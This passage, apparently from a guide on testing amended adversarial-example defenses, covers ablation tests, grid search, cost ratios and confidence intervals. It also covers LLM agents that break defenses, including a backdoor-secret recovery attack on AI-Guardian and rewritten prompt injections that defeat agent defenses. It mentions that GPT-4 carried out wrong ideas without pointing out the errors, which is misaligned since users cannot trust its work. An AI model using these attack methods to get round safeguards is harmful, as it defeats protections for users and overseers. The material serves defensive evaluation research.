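Here the 40% success rate came from an attack that did not average over the randomness. Averaging 20 draws per step recovered most of the lost success. If the rate had stayed near 40% even with several hundred draws per step, the case for the randomness would be much stronger. A sharp drop in success between one sample and two would instead suggest a faulty attack, since an attacker can easily average over two.

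The attack might also fail against the single fixed sample. That could be because the attack is flawed, or because reading only 5% of the neurons makes a detector harder to fool, even without randomness. The tester can separate these explanations by changing the sample size. At 100% of the neurons, the detector is the same as the old one, so the attack should succeed about 90% of the time. If it does, the tester can shrink the sample in stages to see where the attack begins to fail.

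Beating a fixed sample shows only that the attack works in principle, because the same input may fail on other samples.

Amendments that add layers need a different test, in which the tester removes each layer in turn and attacks what remains. The honeypot amendment made two changes, which gives four versions to compare: neither change, random neurons only, extra trapdoors only, and both. Each version needs its own attack, because one designed for the full system may be partly wasted on a removed layer. Each also needs new thresholds, because removing a layer removes its false alarms.

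Removing one layer at a time can still mislead. If two layers catch exactly the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, and a tester might conclude that neither is useful. Removing both would show that the system needs one of them.

The tester should also remove every protective part at once, leaving only the changes that developers made for other reasons, such as a new training schedule. Carlini and colleagues suggest this because those changes can accidentally disrupt an attack. If the stripped model still looks robust, the attack is probably flawed.

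*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) attacks two parts of its system, separately and together. One keeps a record of what the user wants, and the other judges whether each of the agent's actions is acceptable. An untrained version of the system stopped all the original attacks, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including all the legitimate tasks. New attacks succeeded 25% of the time when aimed at the record, 12.5% when aimed at the judge, and 37.5% when aimed at both. A tester who reran only the original attacks would have given this version a perfect score. All three success rates are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

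### Searching without a gradient

Most of these tests rely on a gradient, which may be misleading. If the detector is deterministic, meaning that it always treats the same input in the same way, a tester can also look for adversarial examples by brute force. Nobody could test every permitted change to an image, so Lucas and colleagues search a small slice of the possible changes, a method they call Subspace Grid-sweep:

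1. Choose between one and six directions at right angles to one another. Each direction is a pattern of change across the whole image.
2. Divide each direction into evenly spaced settings, and test every combination that stays within the distortion bound.
3. Test the same number of random points in the same slice.
4. Run PGD, but allow it to move only within the slice.

With B settings for each of K directions, there are at most B^K combinations. Lucas and colleagues used 51 settings for two directions (2,601 combinations) and nine settings for six directions (531,441 combinations).

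In such a small space, a working gradient attack should find nearly everything the grid finds. Lucas and colleagues first tried the method on an undefended model, where PGD with ten restarts succeeded on every vulnerable image, meaning every image for which at least one search found an adversarial example. They then tested k-Winners-Take-All, an earlier defense that switches off all but the most active neurons in each layer and was already known to mask its gradient. One run of PGD succeeded on only 63% of the vulnerable images, compared with 95% for the grid. Twenty runs reached 91%.

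A point on the grid should count as a successful attack only if it fools the classifier and scores below the detector's threshold. A tester who finds such points where PGD finds none has good evidence that the gradient is misleading, and can then repair the attack.

Finding no adversarial examples is much weaker evidence. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, so six directions cover only a tiny part of the space, and the adversarial examples may all lie elsewhere. The grid can also miss examples between its points or, in higher dimensions, near the edge of the allowed region. A randomized detector requires far more computation because the tester has to try every point many times, but testing a version with the random draw fixed avoids this. Grid-sweep is therefore useful for checking a gradient attack, but it cannot measure how robust a detector is.

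### The cost ratio

Once the attack works, the tester can measure what the amendment costs the attacker. The simplest measure is a ratio,

R = (attack cost after the amendment) / (attack cost before it),

with both costs measured at the same success rate, distortion bound and false positive rate. A ratio of 1 means that the amendment has made no difference.

Suppose an attack on the old detector takes 100 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or 10 seconds per image, and succeeds 90% of the time. The developers add randomness, and the attacker responds by averaging the gradient over 20 random draws at every step. The attack now computes 2,000 gradients and takes 200 seconds per image. If it again succeeds 90% of the time, R is 20. Even with this large increase, the attacker needs less than three and a half minutes per image.

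The ratio should therefore always appear with the actual cost and number of queries. UK AISI's automated jailbreak, for example, cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. An amendment with a ratio of 20 would raise these to $6,600 and about 13 million queries. A determined attacker could probably find the money, but would have more trouble hiding the queries.

R must compare attacks with equal success rates, a condition that is easy to overlook. If the 200-second attack succeeds only 60% of the time, it has not yet matched the old one, and the tester should keep going. If it reaches 90% after 600 seconds, R is 60. If more computation no longer helps and the attack stays at 60%, R can't be calculated at 90%. The tester can then compare the two versions of the detector at 60%, and report separately that no attack on the amended one has succeeded more often.

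An attack takes both human time and computation, and combining them into one number hides useful information. Carlini's first attack on the honeypot detector took two and a half hours of his time. A new attack might take twice as long to design, at five hours, and 20 times as much computation to run. The attacker only has to design it once, and anyone who copies the published code can skip that step, but everyone has to run the computation on every input.

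A measured ratio is usually too high. By the time the developers amend a detector, attackers have had months to make the old attack more efficient, whereas the new attack may be somebody's first attempt. The ratio is likely to fall as others improve the new attack.

### How many attacks are enough

Small experiments leave a wide margin of error. In the tests of the honeypot amendment, each figure rests on 50 attacks, ten on each of five models. A success rate of 40% therefore means 20 successes in 50 attempts. For a sample of this size, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook formula. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

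[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.4 and n = 50, z²/n is 0.077. The middle of the interval is 0.438/1.077, or 0.407, and the margin on each side is 0.141/1.077, or 0.131, so the true success rate could plausibly be between 28% and 54%. The same calculation for the unamended detector's 90% gives about 79% to 96%. The two ranges are far apart, so chance alone does not explain the fall from 90% to 40%. But 50 attacks are too few to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 50% one, so it is hard to say whether one version of the amendment is better than another.

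The formula also assumes that the 50 attacks are independent, which they may not be. If one of the five models is easy to attack, all ten attacks on it are likely to succeed. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation ρ, and for groups of m attacks they divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten attacks per model and a correlation of 0.2 give a divisor of 2.8, so the 50 attacks provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval around 40% then runs from about 21% to 62%. If all attacks on a model succeed or fail together, there are only five independent results, and the interval runs from 12% to 77%.

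The correction can be large. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which studies how language models play games, ran repeated trials with the same prompts. Accounting for this grouping widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) shows how to adjust the Wilson interval for grouped results like these by estimating the correlation from the data.

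Running more attacks on the same few models adds little information. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand attacks on each of the five models would give only about as much information as 25 independent ones. If 1,000 attacks were independent, the interval around 40% would shrink to between 37% and 43%. It is therefore better to train more models and attack each one fewer times.

### Who should run the attack

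Developers have to attack their own amendment first, just after spending months trying to make it work. Carlini and colleagues say that developers then need to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that the defense is ineffective. Few people do this well, and a developer who overlooked a weakness while designing the amendment is likely to overlook it again while testing.

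The person who broke the old version is the obvious choice to test the new one, because they already have working code and know the design. They may not test it straight away, as when Carlini left the amended honeypot detector untested in 2020. An original attacker may also keep trying variations on one successful idea, and it was a separate team, He and colleagues, that thought of imitating benign images.

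Independent tests like theirs are scarce. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one set out to re-examine other people's published defenses. Yet the work can be short, as those two and a half hours show. A conference could reasonably ask for a day of outside attack before it accepts an amended defense, since later researchers may spend far longer building on a broken one.

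Developers also need to confirm other people's results by checking the attacker's finished images, as Shan's team did for the honeypot detector. A single run isn't enough for a randomized detector, because some images will pass by luck. Developers should test each image many times and report the share of runs it passed.

### Language models as testers

Language models could make outside testing much more common. In an early trial, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023), GPT-4 wrote all the code for an attack. AI-Guardian, like the honeypot detector, plants a backdoor in a classifier, but it uses the backdoor to correct labels instead of rejecting inputs. A server overwrites certain pixels of each image with a fixed pattern, which makes the classifier swap its labels according to a fixed permutation, and the server then reverses the permutation. The defense depends on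 keeping the pixel locations, the pattern and the permutation secret.

Carlini's attack recovers all three secrets. To find the overwritten pixels, it changes one pixel at a time and looks for changes that leave the output exactly the same, which takes 785 queries for a 28-by-28-pixel image. It works out the order of the labels from the public version of the classifier, by checking which wrong labels are unusually easy to produce. It then adjusts a guess at the pattern until its own copy of the defense gives the same outputs as the real one. The attack recovered each secret perfectly in all 100 test models. On the developers' official models, it lowered robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%, and they acknowledged the break.

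GPT-4 saved Carlini no time. He chose the approach, corrected the mistakes and thought he could have written the code faster himself. When he suggested ideas that turned out to be wrong, GPT-4 implemented them without pointing out the errors.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break image defenses on their own. They started with more than 600,000 papers and found 51 working implementations of published defenses, because most of the code they tried no longer ran. They added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course. For each defense, an agent receives the code, the distortion bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defense. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

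The agent works in four stages: it runs the defense, obtains a usable gradient, tries a single step along it, and then tries many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that first round on published code, it got 31 of the 51 defenses running in the required form. It obtained a gradient for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and completed the full attack on 11. Most of the failures therefore came before the agent tried any attack step. It failed at the first stage on some randomized defenses because their outputs varied slightly between runs, so it treated its correct code as wrong. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library.

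In the final version of their paper, from July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their agents together broke 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they name, broke 30% of the published ones. The attacks were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these success rates probably understate what agents can do now.

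More recent work goes beyond writing code for known attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented new white-box attacks on language models and outperformed the existing ones, and it argues that developers should treat such automated search as the minimum test for a defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a test for prompt injection that needs fewer resources, in which a language model rewrites the attack using a small number of queries. Of five defenses that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on one agent, only one remained effective against the rewritten attacks.

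Automation is especially useful for testing amendments because it helps measure the relative effort of breaking the old and amended versions. A person who has broken the old version will use what they learned on the amended one, so their hours on the two are not directly comparable. A tester can give the same automated agent the same budget for each version, with no memory of the other, and repeat the comparison many times. This works only if the agent can beat the old version, because otherwise its failure against the amended one doesn't show that the amendment helped.

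### When the attack fails

Even a capable automated attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *APEX* tried AutoDojo on one combination of agent and tasks, where AutoDojo did little better than the original attacks. The paper left this result out of its main tests, explaining that the attack had put little additional pressure on the defense. That was sensible, because including the result would have made the defense look as if it had survived an adaptive attack.

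*The Attacker Moves Second* points out that human experts regularly defeat language-model defenses that existing automated attacks have failed to break. It criticizes evaluations that use only fixed collections of prompts, or that run general-purpose automated attacks with little compute.

A failed attack is more informative if the tester has ruled out the common mistakes. Besides looking for the warning signs of a misleading gradient, the tester can double the number of steps in the attack. If the success rate goes up, the original attack had not finished. Several different attacks are better than several versions of one, and Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds on it. For example, if two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, a test with either one alone would show 60 images protected, but if the attacks have no image in common, the detector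 protects only 20.

When no attack succeeds in n attempts, the upper end of the Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), which is about 7% for 50 attempts. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that this is close to the "rule of three", a common shortcut that divides 3 by the number of attempts and here gives 6%. A tester who sees no successes in 50 attempts can therefore say that this attack would probably succeed less than about 7% of the time on similar inputs, but the calculation doesn't apply to attacks that nobody has tried.

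A certificate, such as the proof that randomized smoothing provides, covers untried attacks. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but list several drawbacks. As of 2019, the proofs generally required a model designed for the purpose, and they often covered far smaller changes than the best uncertified defenses appeared to withstand. A proof about one set of images also doesn't extend to new images. For a detector, the proof would have to show that no allowed change both fools the classifier and evades detection.

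The best attack on a detector gives an upper limit on the number of images it protects, and a certificate gives a lower limit. Suppose the best attack on the old detector left 30 of 100 test images safe, and a certificate for the amended version covers 35 of the same images. The amendment has then improved protection on that set at the stated distortion bound, whatever attacks people invent later. If the certificate covers only 20 images and the best attack on the amended version leaves 60 safe, the true number is between 20 and 60, and the amended detector could be worse than the old one.
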